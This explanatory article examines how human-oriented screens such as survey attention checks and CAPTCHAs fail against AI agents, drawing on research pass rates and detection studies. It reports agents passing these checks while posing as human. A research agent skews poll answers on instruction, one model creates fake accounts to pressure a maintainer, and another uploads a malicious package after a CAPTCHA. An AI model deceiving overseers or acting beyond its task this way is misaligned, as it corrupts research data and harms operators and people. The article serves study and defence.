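# Checks designed to catch human cheats, and how they fail against AI agents

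## What these screens assume about the people they check

A screen is a check that an institution uses to decide whom or what to let through. Survey researchers put attention checks into questionnaires to catch people who answer without reading. Websites show CAPTCHAs, short puzzles that people can solve but automated programs, in theory, cannot. Universities watch candidates by webcam during remote exams (proctoring) and run essays through plagiarism software. "Know your customer" (KYC) rules require financial firms to establish who a new client is, and many firms do this by comparing an identity document with a face on camera.

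Designers built these checks mostly with humans in mind, around the ways a careless or dishonest person gives themselves away. These human failure modes include skimming a long instruction, copying a paragraph, and glancing at notes off screen. An AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, for example by operating a web browser) may not have these weaknesses, and it does not get bored partway through a long questionnaire.

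### Why institutions test a stand-in

Institutions usually find it hard to check directly what they want to know about people. An hour's conversation would probably show an examiner whether a student understands the material, but nobody has an hour for each of 600 students. So the institution measures something easier to check that normally goes along with what it cares about, such as attention, visual skill, presence, a matching face or original wording.

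Attention checks illustrate the substitution well. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, introduced a tool for detecting participants who add noise to the data by not following instructions. Kung and colleagues (2018) describe the typical check of this type as a long instruction with the cue to the right answer hidden inside it. Anyone who skims will miss the cue. A simpler check, the instructed-response item, tells the respondent which option to choose, and Kung and colleagues credit items like it with great success in screening out careless respondents.

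These checks have succeeded at catching careless people. Survey researchers long took for granted that respondents were people at all. Sean Westwood, a professor of government at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answers surveys. In the abstract that the DC Sociological Society reprinted in *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he describes the field's founding assumption as "a coherent response is a human response" and considers it no longer tenable.

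Plagiarism software makes a similar substitution, as Turnitin, its best-known vendor, acknowledges. Turnitin compares a submission with web pages, periodicals and earlier student papers, and reports what percentage of the text matches. It tells instructors that this is a similarity score, "not a plagiarism score", since a paper full of properly cited quotations can score high. Turnitin's *Plagiarism and what are acceptable similarity scores?* leaves the judgement to the instructor. The company's warning mostly concerns high scores, which might lead an instructor to accuse an honest student. A low score gets less scrutiny but needs just as much interpretation. It shows that the text does not match the database, and the instructor then assumes that the student wrote it.

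The table describes the five main screens in these terms. A liveness check, in the fourth row, tests whether a face or voice in front of the sensor belongs to a person who is present.

| Screen | Human failure mode | What the screen records | What the institution infers from a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention check | People skim and tire | Answers to a few trap questions | A person read the other questions too |
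| CAPTCHA | People need time for every puzzle | The answer to a puzzle, sometimes with signs of how the visitor browses | A person is there, so nobody is signing up by the thousand |
| Remote exam proctoring | People look away, talk or bring in a helper | Webcam, microphone and screen activity | The candidate worked alone and without help |
| Identity check or interview | An impostor has the wrong face and may stumble over personal details | A document, a face or voice, often a liveness check, sometimes a live conversation | The person present is the one on the document |
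| Plagiarism check | People copy, because writing takes effort | Overlap between the submission and a database | The student wrote the work |

Unlike the other checks, the CAPTCHA was designed to stop programs. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) defines it as a test that most humans can pass and current computer programs cannot. Its inventors were worried about volume. In November 1999 a website had asked its readers to vote for the best graduate school in computer science, and students at two universities wrote programs to do the voting. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. A patient student could have voted repeatedly by hand, but only slowly. A CAPTCHA relies on that slowness, because a cheat who can't use a program has to work at human speed.

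Von Ahn and colleagues were unusually frank about their assumptions. They argued that nobody can prove a program will never pass a test that humans pass, since the human brain is itself a kind of program that passes it. They borrowed a method from cryptography instead. The designer picks a problem that AI researchers agree is hard, and shows that any program that beats the test could also solve that problem. Their definition covers only "current" programs, and they noted that many AI researchers expect all such problems to be solved eventually, at which point the designer would need a new one.

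In their mathematics, repetition can widen any gap between human and program success, however small, provided that humans are ahead. That condition applies well beyond CAPTCHAs. A program that passes a puzzle 10% of the time will pass two in a row only 1% of the time. But suppose people pass a check 90% of the time and an agent passes it 95% of the time. After two rounds, 81% of the people and about 90% of the agents remain. When agents are ahead, adding more trap questions to a survey or more puzzles to a sign-up page removes a larger share of honest people than of agents.

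### Measuring how well a screen works

A violation is a session or submission that breaks the rule behind the screen. Take 100 remote exam sessions, 20 of them violations, and a proctoring system that sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Honest sessions | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| All sessions | 19 | 81 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of violations that the screen flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The miss rate is the share that it lets through, 5 of 20, or 25%, and the two always add up to one. The false-flag rate is the share of honest sessions that the screen wrongly flags, 4 of 80, or 5%. The flag rate is the share of all sessions that the screen flags, 19 of 100. It combines the other figures:

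flag rate = (share of violations × detection rate) + (share of honest sessions × false-flag rate)

With these numbers, that is 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.19.

The university normally sees only the 19 flagged sessions. It can investigate those and may work out that 4 of the students were honest, but the 5 missed violations are among the 81 passes, which nobody has a reason to review. Without knowing about those 5, the university cannot calculate the detection rate. If that rate falls, the flag rate falls too, which looks like less cheating. A silent failure is a drop in the detection rate that an institution's routine figures do not show.

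In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) describe a real case as an illustration, not a new finding. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They recruited through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online studies. In a pilot, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. For the main study, they added four protections. A CAPTCHA stopped 0.2% of participants, a background bot detector gave 2.7% a suspicious score, a trap visible only to software caught 1.6%, and 4.7% tried to copy or paste.

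All four figures are flag rates. Rilla and colleagues could not convert them into detection rates because they had no independent count of violations. They had reason to suspect that the checks missed some violations, since several participants gave identical nonsensical answers even though they had passed the trap, earned perfect scores from the bot detector and never tried to paste.

Only 2 of the 16 participants whom the trap caught also had low scores from the bot detector. The detector may have missed the other 14, but the two screens may instead have been measuring different things. A person who gets answers from a chatbot can set off a trap for AI, and a bot detector would still be correct to classify them as human.

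### What agents can do in late 2026

Current agents use a computer much as a person does, by looking at images of the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. On OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks, *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) lists four models with published success rates between 78.7% and 86.1%, against a human reference of 72.4%. In the paper's own runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 91%, at roughly 90 seconds a task, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did as well for 11 cents a task. Those runs used a representative subset of the tasks and gave partial credit, so their scores are not directly comparable with the human figure. The harder OSWorld 2.0 has 108 workflows that take a person about 1.6 hours at the median (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). Astra scored up to 76.9% on a subset of them, taking about 21 minutes each. The research organisation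 Epoch AI has also tested models on its own office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average of 65% for the leading models, and a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

A screen uses a few seconds or minutes of narrow behaviour as evidence of how someone will do the rest of the job. An agent that would make a poor colleague may still produce that behaviour easily. Checks that work mainly by taking up a human cheat's time are also a weaker deterrent when an agent can do each task for 11 cents.

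### Three situations that look alike

Reports of AI getting past a screen often run together events that differ in who decided to break the rule.

In the most familiar case, a person cheats with an AI tool. A student hands in a chatbot's essay, or a paid survey-taker lets an agent fill in the questionnaire. The person knows the rule and hides the breach. Rilla and colleagues describe a continuum from partial help, such as translation or better wording, to handing over the entire study, with no clear cut-off between them. Which screens can work depends on where a case falls on that continuum. A person who gets partial help is still at the keyboard, so a test for human presence correctly detects the person but not the AI's help. With full delegation, there may be no one reading the questions.

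In open delegation, someone asks an agent to fill in a form or open an account for them, with no wish to deceive anybody, and the agent runs into a CAPTCHA. This technically violates the test, since a program is trying to get in. Yet one agent opening one email account for one owner does none of the damage that worried von Ahn and colleagues, who had in mind programs that opened thousands of accounts a minute. They also mention an older arrangement based on openness, in which a website uses a tag to ask search engines' programs to stay away. Those programs generally comply because they usually belong to large companies, but the tag doesn't guarantee that anyone else's will. An institution that wants to admit declared agents and keep out hidden ones therefore needs a rule that distinguishes between them, rather than a ban on all programs.

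In the third situation, the user asks for a result and the agent, on its own initiative, chooses a way of getting it that breaks someone's rules. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a model that created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer during a cybersecurity test. No real-world harm resulted, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls the test conditions deliberately permissive. Many institutions rely on deterrence as much as on detection. Students fear expulsion, and survey-takers fear losing their accounts. In this situation, no person has weighed those penalties before the agent breaks the rule.

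Survey researchers have also objected to mixed categories, though they divide the categories differently. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accuse Westwood and much of the related literature of conflating people who use an LLM to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after a human gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a managed panel of respondents without human involvement. They have a stake in the matter, since one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood's article rejected their reply. The distinction still seems right, because passing one quality check doesn't show that an agent could keep up a credible account history for months while a panel company compares its behaviour across many surveys.

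However, their third category is easy to confuse with an agent acting on its own initiative. "Without human involvement" describes how the agent runs, but a person who set it up to collect survey fees has still decided to cheat, so everything the agent does afterwards counts as cheating with a tool.

Some apparent AI cheating involves no AI. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman describes a global trade in filling out surveys for money, with social networks for swapping advice and a market in worker identification numbers. He found that apparent bots were often people in other countries who knew little English. Natalia Pinzón, a geographer who studies the integrity of survey data, says in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that coordinated human fraud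 is part of the problem, and that some of the people behind fraudulent answers use LLMs to write them. A count of suspicious responses cannot separate these groups, and a better bot detector would not help much with Litman's survey-takers, because they are human.

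## Attention checks in online surveys

People who fill in online surveys for researchers mostly do it for money, and the pay is usually low. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid $1.25 for a five-minute questionnaire. Because the payment is the same however long they take, respondents can earn more per hour by reading less carefully, and survey researchers have developed a range of checks to catch those who do.

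### The checks and the people they catch

Instructed-answer checks, such as a line telling respondents to tick "disagree" among twenty rows of opinions, catch people who skim. Timing checks catch them too, because survey software records how long each page stays open, and two seconds is too short to read three paragraphs.

Trap questions are meant to catch respondents who say yes to everything. The researcher asks whether the respondent has ever visited the moon, or lives in a town that does not exist. Survey-takers who want to qualify for more paid studies have a reason to say yes each time. The Association for Psychological Science describes research in which problem respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, said yes more often than no.

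Consistency items catch people who click at random or forget what they made up. In a test at Prolific described in *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026), participants rated early in the survey how far they preferred working in teams to working alone, and later marked "I prefer to work alone" as true or false. Honest people also make mistakes on these items, and about 15% of the human participants answered inconsistently.

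Open-ended questions work against lazy respondents because typing a sentence takes more effort than clicking a button. Researchers also expected them to expose simple bots, which could click through multiple-choice items but not write a sensible explanation. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024) describes asking people to justify their answers in writing as best practice "until recently".

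The newest check, the reverse shibboleth, targets AI agents and people who paste questions into a chatbot. It is a task that a machine can do easily but few people can do in the middle of a survey, such as reciting the US Constitution or solving an integral, so a correct answer is suspicious. Careless respondents can pass easily, because "I don't know" is an acceptable answer and also the quickest.

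### Westwood's experiment

Sean Westwood's agent got past nearly all of these checks. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood gave a small OpenAI reasoning model a persona with an age, sex, race, education, income, home state and political party, which he drew at random in proportions based on census estimates. The agent kept a record of its earlier answers and had one set of general instructions, with no guidance on particular questions. Westwood ran each core experiment 300 times, with a new persona each time.

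One study tested an AI agent on 20 attention checks from four published papers. Nine tested reading comprehension, eight tested whether the respondent followed an instruction, two asked for a promise to pay attention and one required reasoning. The agent answered each check as 300 different personas and made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

Publicity for the study has also cited about 43,000 tests, which seems to refer to the 43,800 evaluations in the whole analysis. Those evaluations covered 139 questions, many of them personality scales or questions about rent, children and politics, which nobody can pass or fail. The 99.8% pass rate applies only to the 6,000 attention-check tests.

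The evidence is a little narrower than the 6,000 total suggests, because the test repeated the same 20 questions 300 times each. The 10 errors all fell on two of those questions, and the repeats give little information about how the agent would handle a new one. To save time, Westwood had the model answer directly, without the part of the system that imitates a person's pace, typing and mouse movements, so the 99.8% figure covers only the agent's answers. He showed separately that the complete system could fill in a survey on a commercial platform, but he did not test checks on behaviour, such as timing, at the same scale.

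The agent made no errors on the trap questions. It declined 97.7% of the reverse shibboleths and always answered as a human when asked whether it was a human or an LLM. Instructions seem to matter a lot. When Xu and Malkin tested three commercial browser agents on surveys, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused questionnaires not meant for them.

Westwood's agent identified 74.8% of US state capitals, which he considers unrealistically high for a typical respondent, although its score fell to 30% for personas who had not finished high school. Its written answers, including their spelling mistakes, also varied with the persona's education. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that software for detecting machine-written text readily caught naive AI use, but its performance fell towards chance when agents mimicked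 a whole respondent in this way. Combining clues from a respondent's behaviour raised the average score by 0.14 over the best existing detector, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### What a few added responses can do

Westwood put the cost of a typical completed survey at about five cents. If the survey pays $1.50, nearly all of that is profit.

In his best-known calculation, he took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents, and worked out how many added responses would put the other candidate ahead. It would have taken 10 to 52, depending on the poll, and 55 to 97 to give that candidate a lead outside the margin of error.

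The number of added responses needed to reverse a poll's result depends on the lead and the size of the poll, and would be the same for human cheats as for AI agents. A candidate who leads by a share L in a poll of n people has L × n more supporters than their rival, so slightly more than L × n added responses for the rival will reverse the order. In a poll of 1,599 people, a lead of one percentage point is 16 people, so the range of 10 to 52 added responses corresponds to leads of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 points. A ten-point lead would take 160 added responses.

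Westwood notes that an attacker would also need accounts on the panel, and that the panel would have to select those accounts for the poll. He thinks polls that recruit by random telephone number or postal address are probably immune.

Unusually, the agent can skew the answers to one question while disturbing little of the rest of the data. When Westwood instructed it to favour Republicans, the Republican share in a question about the 2028 election rose from 38.3% to 97.3%. When it was instructed to favour Democrats, that share fell to 1%. The personas' reported party affiliations barely changed, so a pollster who checked whether the sample had the right mix of Democrats and Republicans would have seen nothing wrong.

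AI agents can also bias scientific experiments, even when nobody intends them to. Westwood repeated a study of whether Americans are more willing to strike a non-democracy than a democracy. The agent correctly guessed the hypothesis in over 84% of trials, and its answers showed an effect 24.4 percentage points larger than an earlier replication with people had found. An agent like this can produce the effect the researcher hoped to find, whereas careless humans mostly add random noise, which tends to hide real effects.

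### How filtering can raise the agents' share

An AI agent that reads every item and remembers its earlier answers looks like an ideal respondent, because it follows instructions buried in long passages and doesn't contradict itself. A researcher who keeps only the responses that do best on attention and consistency checks will therefore exclude some people but almost no agents.

Suppose a survey collects 1,000 responses, and its attention check passes 95% of careful people, 40% of careless people and all AI agents (rounding up Westwood's figure).

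| | Collected | Passed | Share of the cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful people | 700 | 665 | 81.6% |
| Careless people | 250 | 100 | 12.3% |
| Agents | 50 | 50 | 6.1% |
| All | 1,000 | 815 | 100% |

The check reduces the share of careless people in the sample from 25% to about 12%, as intended. It also raises the share of agents from 5% to 6.1%, because agents pass more often than people do.

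That rise is small, but the problem gets worse if careless people find out about agents. Suppose 100 of the 250 careless people hand their surveys to agents, so that the sample contains 700 careful people, 150 careless people and 150 agents. Of the 875 responses that pass, 150, or 17.1%, come from agents. The detection rate, counting both careless and agent responses as violations, falls from 50% to 30%. The flag rate also falls, from 18.5% to 12.5%, so the failure looks like an improvement in the panel.

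Gordon's test at Prolific gives mixed support to the assumption that agents pass attention checks more often than people. The 125 human participants, whom Prolific had chosen for their high approval ratings, passed the checks 86% of the time, while five agents averaged 68%. At those rates, excluding everyone who failed would have reduced the agents' share. But only one of the five agents, which Prolific had built itself, failed at a significant rate, and some of the others passed more often than the humans. Someone who is cheating for money has a strong incentive to use an agent that passes.

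Researchers still use these checks against AI. *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, a study of wellbeing, asked 509 participants to type a highlighted word and copy its odd capitalization, partly to screen out AI-generated responses. The study excluded 69 people for a wrong or blank answer. Westwood's agent almost never failed a task of this kind, so most of the 69 were probably human.

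### How common AI answers are in real panels

Westwood showed that an agent can pass attention checks, but he does not claim that agents dominate survey panels. Three later studies tried to measure AI use, and all included both Prolific and MTurk.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave 12 AI detection tests to 211 people in person to learn how often real humans fail, a step that most such work leaves out. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of the humans failed them. Five tests separated people from agents well. These relied on typing patterns, instructions that only software would read, a multipart reverse shibboleth and an automated bot score, and none was an ordinary attention check.

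Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five checks. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on MTurk. It was 8.6% at the survey company Verasight, 10.8% on CloudResearch's Connect panel and 19.6% on a Qualtrics panel.

These are flag rates. Rearranging the formula for the flag rate gives an estimate of the true share:

share of violations = (flag rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)

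If the tests catch every agent, the estimate falls from 6.0% to 3.7% on Prolific and from 41.0% to about 40% on MTurk. The Prolific figure did not differ significantly from the in-person one, so the true share of agents there could be zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that people at home may look up answers or paste text, which nobody does in front of a research assistant. That would make these estimates too high, while any agents the tests missed would make them too low.

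The second study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, was led by Prolific's Andrew Gordon and covers 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. The team's detector flagged 11–16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform.

Xu and Malkin used records of typing and pasting to count a broader group, respondents who had written at least one open-ended answer with an LLM's help.

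| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed at least one of five AI tests | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Responses from an automated environment | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Xu and Malkin | Respondents with at least one open answer that an LLM apparently helped to write | Under 10% | Over 80% |

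The studies found different rates, partly because they counted different things, but the two platforms ranked in the same order each time. Agents were probably rare on Prolific at the time of these studies, and MTurk seems to have had a serious problem of some kind. (MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.) Xu and Malkin collected their data in July and August 2025, before browser agents were widely available, and found no browser agents. All their MTurk workers had approval ratings above 98%, so filtering on reputation had not kept AI-written answers out.

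*Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that anyone could join through a public link. The researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of them.

A count of agents also leaves out people who don't use AI but change their behaviour because of it. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM pollution" for any involvement of LLMs in tasks that should measure human responses. The term includes what the paper calls spillover. For example, participants in a cooperation game may trust a partner less if they suspect that the partner is a machine. Tighter controls against agents could make this worse by reminding participants that agents might be there.

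### The panel companies' replies

The companies that sell access to respondents have responded to Westwood, whose findings they have a commercial interest in disputing. They mainly argue that demonstrating a threat does not show how common it is. Prolific's chief executive calls the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" in an open letter, Bradley (2026), *The AI agent debate in online research*. Independent figures from Zhang and colleagues mostly support his claim for Prolific's own platform.

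CloudResearch's *The AI Bot Threat to Survey Research* reports "zero confirmed cases" of advanced agents, after a year in which the company reviewed 300 million surveys. That figure counts only what the company's own system caught. An outsider would learn much more by re-testing a random sample of the respondents it passed. The figure is also hard to reconcile with a sales video for CloudResearch's survey platform on the same web page, in which the narrator warns that people are using AI tools and agents to flood surveys "by the thousands".

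Rothschild and colleagues' argument about account histories is better. Leib Litman, who co-founded CloudResearch, compares Westwood's test to taking money from a piggy bank instead of a bank vault. Companies that run their own panels can also limit how many surveys an account takes and ban it permanently. Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) describes further checks on phone numbers and public records, and concludes that nobody would gain from deploying a sophisticated agent on such a panel. These measures make it harder to create fake people in bulk, but they are weaker against a verified person who signs in and lets an agent answer the surveys.

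The argument from cost also has some support. Zhang and colleagues invited an expert to build an agent with full knowledge of their tests, and after repeated refinement the tests never caught it. But each run took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1, so using the agent to earn the fee would lose money. Someone who wanted to sway a poll might still pay for it, since 52 responses would cost about $324, but they would also need the accounts.

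Gordon also objects, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, that Westwood never compared his agent with real people, which Westwood acknowledges in his paper. The missing comparison matters for the claim that the agent resembles a human, but much less for the claim that it passes attention checks, because the researchers who wrote those checks had already decided what counts as a pass.

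The remaining dispute is whether Prolific's own detector works. In Gordon's test it caught all 125 agent runs and wrongly flagged none of the human participants. Those runs came from five agents, 25 each, so the result is strong evidence that the detector catches those five but weak evidence that it would catch others. Whether it works also affects how to read the low figures in the Prolific-led study. The responses it flagged there were of poor quality, like those of old-fashioned scripted bots, whereas LLM agents that the team ran through the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. Gordon takes this to mean that there were no LLM agents among the participants, but a detector that missed the good agents would have produced the same pattern.

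Prolific offers customers twice the cost of any response in which an agent is detected, but it pays nothing when an agent is missed. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the study's claims because Prolific has not released its detector to them. Rothschild and colleagues make a similar complaint about Westwood's code. He published his analysis code but, to prevent misuse, withheld the scripts that enter answers into a live survey. Gordon has publicly invited Westwood to run his agent against Prolific's checks.

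## CAPTCHAs

Designers have always built CAPTCHAs to stop programs, but programs have been beating them for more than twenty years. Whenever programs can solve one kind of puzzle, designers look for another, much as von Ahn and colleagues expected.

*Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the premise of CAPTCHAs as economic. A puzzle should take little effort for a person but substantial resources for software, and anyone who opens accounts at machine speed has to spend those resources every time. On this view, a CAPTCHA that no longer separates people from programs can still be useful, because it may slow the programs down.

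### From warped letters to background scores

The earliest CAPTCHAs showed distorted text, on the theory that only people could read it. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces how the tests changed as AI improved. Neural networks learned to read the letters better than people, so designers switched to photographs and asked visitors to pick out particular objects. Image-recognition models learned to do that too. Companies such as Arkose Labs then introduced logic puzzles in which the visitor rotates an object or matches icons. These worked until AI models could reason about images. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on older logic puzzles, the models scored 100% on an animal-picking task and 80–90% on a harder one with a bingo grid.

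Websites still use the old puzzles. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (Wu, Hu et al., 2026) found CAPTCHAs on 2,095 of 10,000 well-connected websites, and simulated browsing between sites to estimate how often a visitor would meet each type. Image grids accounted for about 71% of encounters and distorted text for about 17%. Distorted text now offers almost no resistance. *HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) tested eight models on it, and four transcribed every sample correctly.

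A newer kind of CAPTCHA scores each visitor in the background, so it doesn't need a puzzle. Roundtable, which sells a rival product, reports in *Proof of Human* that Google claims its reCAPTCHA v3 analyses mouse movements, typing and browsing history. Other systems look mainly at the visitor's device and network connection. Some show a puzzle only when the score is inconclusive.

The older way to get past these puzzles is to pay people to solve them. *Problems: Proof of Personhood* quotes an April 2026 industry study which found that many solving services now combine AI with paid human solvers. A paid solver really is a person, as the test requires, but the account then goes to whoever paid. Human solvers also cap the cost of an attack, because however hard a puzzle is for software, an attacker never has to pay more than a person would charge to solve it.

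### Pass rates from 6% to 90%

Researchers have tested AI agents on CAPTCHAs many times since 2025, with very different results.

*Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Halligan, a system built specifically to solve visual CAPTCHAs. Halligan solved 1,577 of 2,600 challenges, or 60.7%. It typically took 4.5 seconds to work out an answer and 6.3 seconds to enter it, comparable with human solving times of 3 to 42 seconds.

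*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose agents. The best, which ran on OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0% of the puzzles, while people solved 93.3%. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* used Google's demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2, the image-grid version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed in 60% of sessions, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. The most recent test, *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), compared three commercial models with people on 4,000 puzzles.

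| Test | Puzzles | Best general-purpose model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 2,600 challenges, 26 types | 60.7% (a purpose-built system) | Not compared on pass rate |
| Luo and colleagues | 225 puzzles, 20 types | 40.0% | 93.3% |
| Roundtable | Live reCAPTCHA v2, 75 sessions | 60% of sessions | Not tested |
| Wu and colleagues | 1,000 puzzles, 18 types, weighted by how often visitors meet them | 40.2% | Not compared |
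| Liu and colleagues | 27 new types aimed at agents' weaknesses | 5.9% | 98.8% |
| Song and colleagues | 10 types on uncluttered pages | 90.0% | Not compared |
| *CaptchaArena* | 4,000 puzzles, 20 types | 69.2% | 94.1% |

The newest models in the table, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are older than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which now do well on desktop tasks. So the figures probably understate what agents could do by December 2026.

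Still, a strong model can get badly stuck on a CAPTCHA. In September 2026 Anthropic published a transcript from a hacking test in which its model Mythos 5 met one while registering an account with a public software index. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes a description of the model going over the same images repeatedly, unable to settle on the odd one out, until the challenge expired. Syzov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Finds That Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHA* that the CAPTCHA took up hundreds of the transcript's 1,022 pages. The puzzle slowed the model considerably, but the model eventually uploaded its malicious package to the index.

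### Why the figures disagree

Differences in model capability explain only part of the disagreement between these tests. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 7.8% in Wu and colleagues' test when it worked through a browser framework and 23.6% when it controlled the mouse directly, but it scored at least 49.4% in *CaptchaArena*.

The framework explains part of the gap. It handles an image as a single object, so an agent that depends on it cannot click on a particular spot inside a picture or drag a piece into place. All four agents that used it scored zero on six of the 18 puzzle types. With direct mouse control, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 40% of the puzzles in one of those six types and 50% in another, but it still scored zero on the other four.

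Wu and colleagues weighted each CAPTCHA type by its share of encounters on the web, so the two kinds of image grid determine most of the score. If every type had counted equally, the browser version of Claude Sonnet 4 would have scored about 19% instead of 7.8%. The weighted figure is a better estimate of how an agent would perform across the web as it is, but for an operator who uses one particular puzzle, the figure for that puzzle is more useful.

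Even puzzles that look alike can differ a lot in how hard they are for AI models. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 64% of grids made of nine separate pictures, but only 15% of those that divide one large picture into 16 squares. Roundtable saw the same pattern on Google's page, where the models solved between 23% and 56% of the simplest grids and at most 1.9% of those with objects spanning several squares.

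Many of the failures were close. On the 16-square grids, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 70 points out of 100 when Wu and colleagues gave partial credit. Of Halligan's failures, 27.4% were near misses, such as one wrong letter or a slider a few pixels out, and under 4% came from misunderstanding the instructions. A small gain in accuracy can therefore raise the pass rate sharply, so a low score today is weak evidence that a puzzle will keep stopping AI agents.

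Song and colleagues varied the conditions one at a time. When they surrounded the puzzle with irrelevant and misleading content, the best model on plain pages, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 90.0% to 79.2%, although GPT-5.4 stayed at about 70%. Harder versions of five puzzle types had a bigger effect. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged almost 98% on the ordinary versions and 62.0% on the hard ones.

Time limits hurt models that deliberate. GPT-5 did worst in Roundtable's test largely because it kept checking and changing its answers until the challenge timed out. Liu and colleagues found that people needed 31 seconds on average for the new puzzles, while models that reasoned at length could take 16 to 77 minutes on a complex one. A strict limit would stop those models, but it relies on agents staying slow, and it would affect slow readers and people with disabilities first.

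The 5.9% in the table also calls for caution, because Liu and colleagues chose puzzle types for being hard. They kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash failed more than 70% of a pilot set and people passed more than 90%, so that model's low scores are partly a product of the selection. However, GPT-5.2 played no part in the selection and did hardly better, so the gap in early 2026 was real. How long it lasts depends on whether designers can keep finding such puzzles, as they have had to do since CAPTCHAs used warped letters.

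### Attempts and sessions

Most benchmarks count single attempts, but a website usually lets a visitor try again. If an agent passes a share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent solves a CAPTCHA on 40% of attempts and gets five attempts per session, its chance of failing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so it gets through in about 92% of sessions.

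Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that cannot do one kind of puzzle will usually fail the next puzzle of that kind too. *CaptchaArena* reports that a small model trained on CAPTCHAs for the study solved 70.5% of puzzles on the first try and 86.0% within five tries. Five independent tries would have brought the figure to 99.8%, but the model failed some puzzles nearly every time. A live site would usually offer a new puzzle after a failure, which helps the agent, but it might also treat repeated failures as suspicious. The 92% is best read as what the agent could achieve if its failures were due only to chance.

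In Roundtable's figures, the agents' success rate is much higher per session than per attempt. The 75 sessions involved 388 attempts, counting each image that an agent tried to label. Assuming 25 sessions per model, 36 sessions succeeded, which is nearly half of the sessions but only about one success for every 11 attempts. The ranking of models also depends on which unit is counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on individual simple grids, by 56.3% to 47.1%, but lost to it by session.

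A site can also require several correct answers in a row, which favours people because they still do better than agents on most CAPTCHA tests. At the *CaptchaArena* success rates, and again assuming independence, about 83% of people would pass three puzzles in a row, compared with 33% of runs by the best commercial model. But the site would turn away about one person in six, and those people may not come back, while an agent that fails can start again.

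Two groups of researchers draw nearly opposite conclusions from similar pass rates because they have different aims. Song and colleagues want to know whether an agent could stand in for a person on protected websites, and they call current agents "brittle". Liu and colleagues are designing a defence, and they write that "a pass rate of even 50% is a critical failure". Both are right, because a 45% pass rate is too low for an assistant that has to book somebody's flight but high enough for a spammer.

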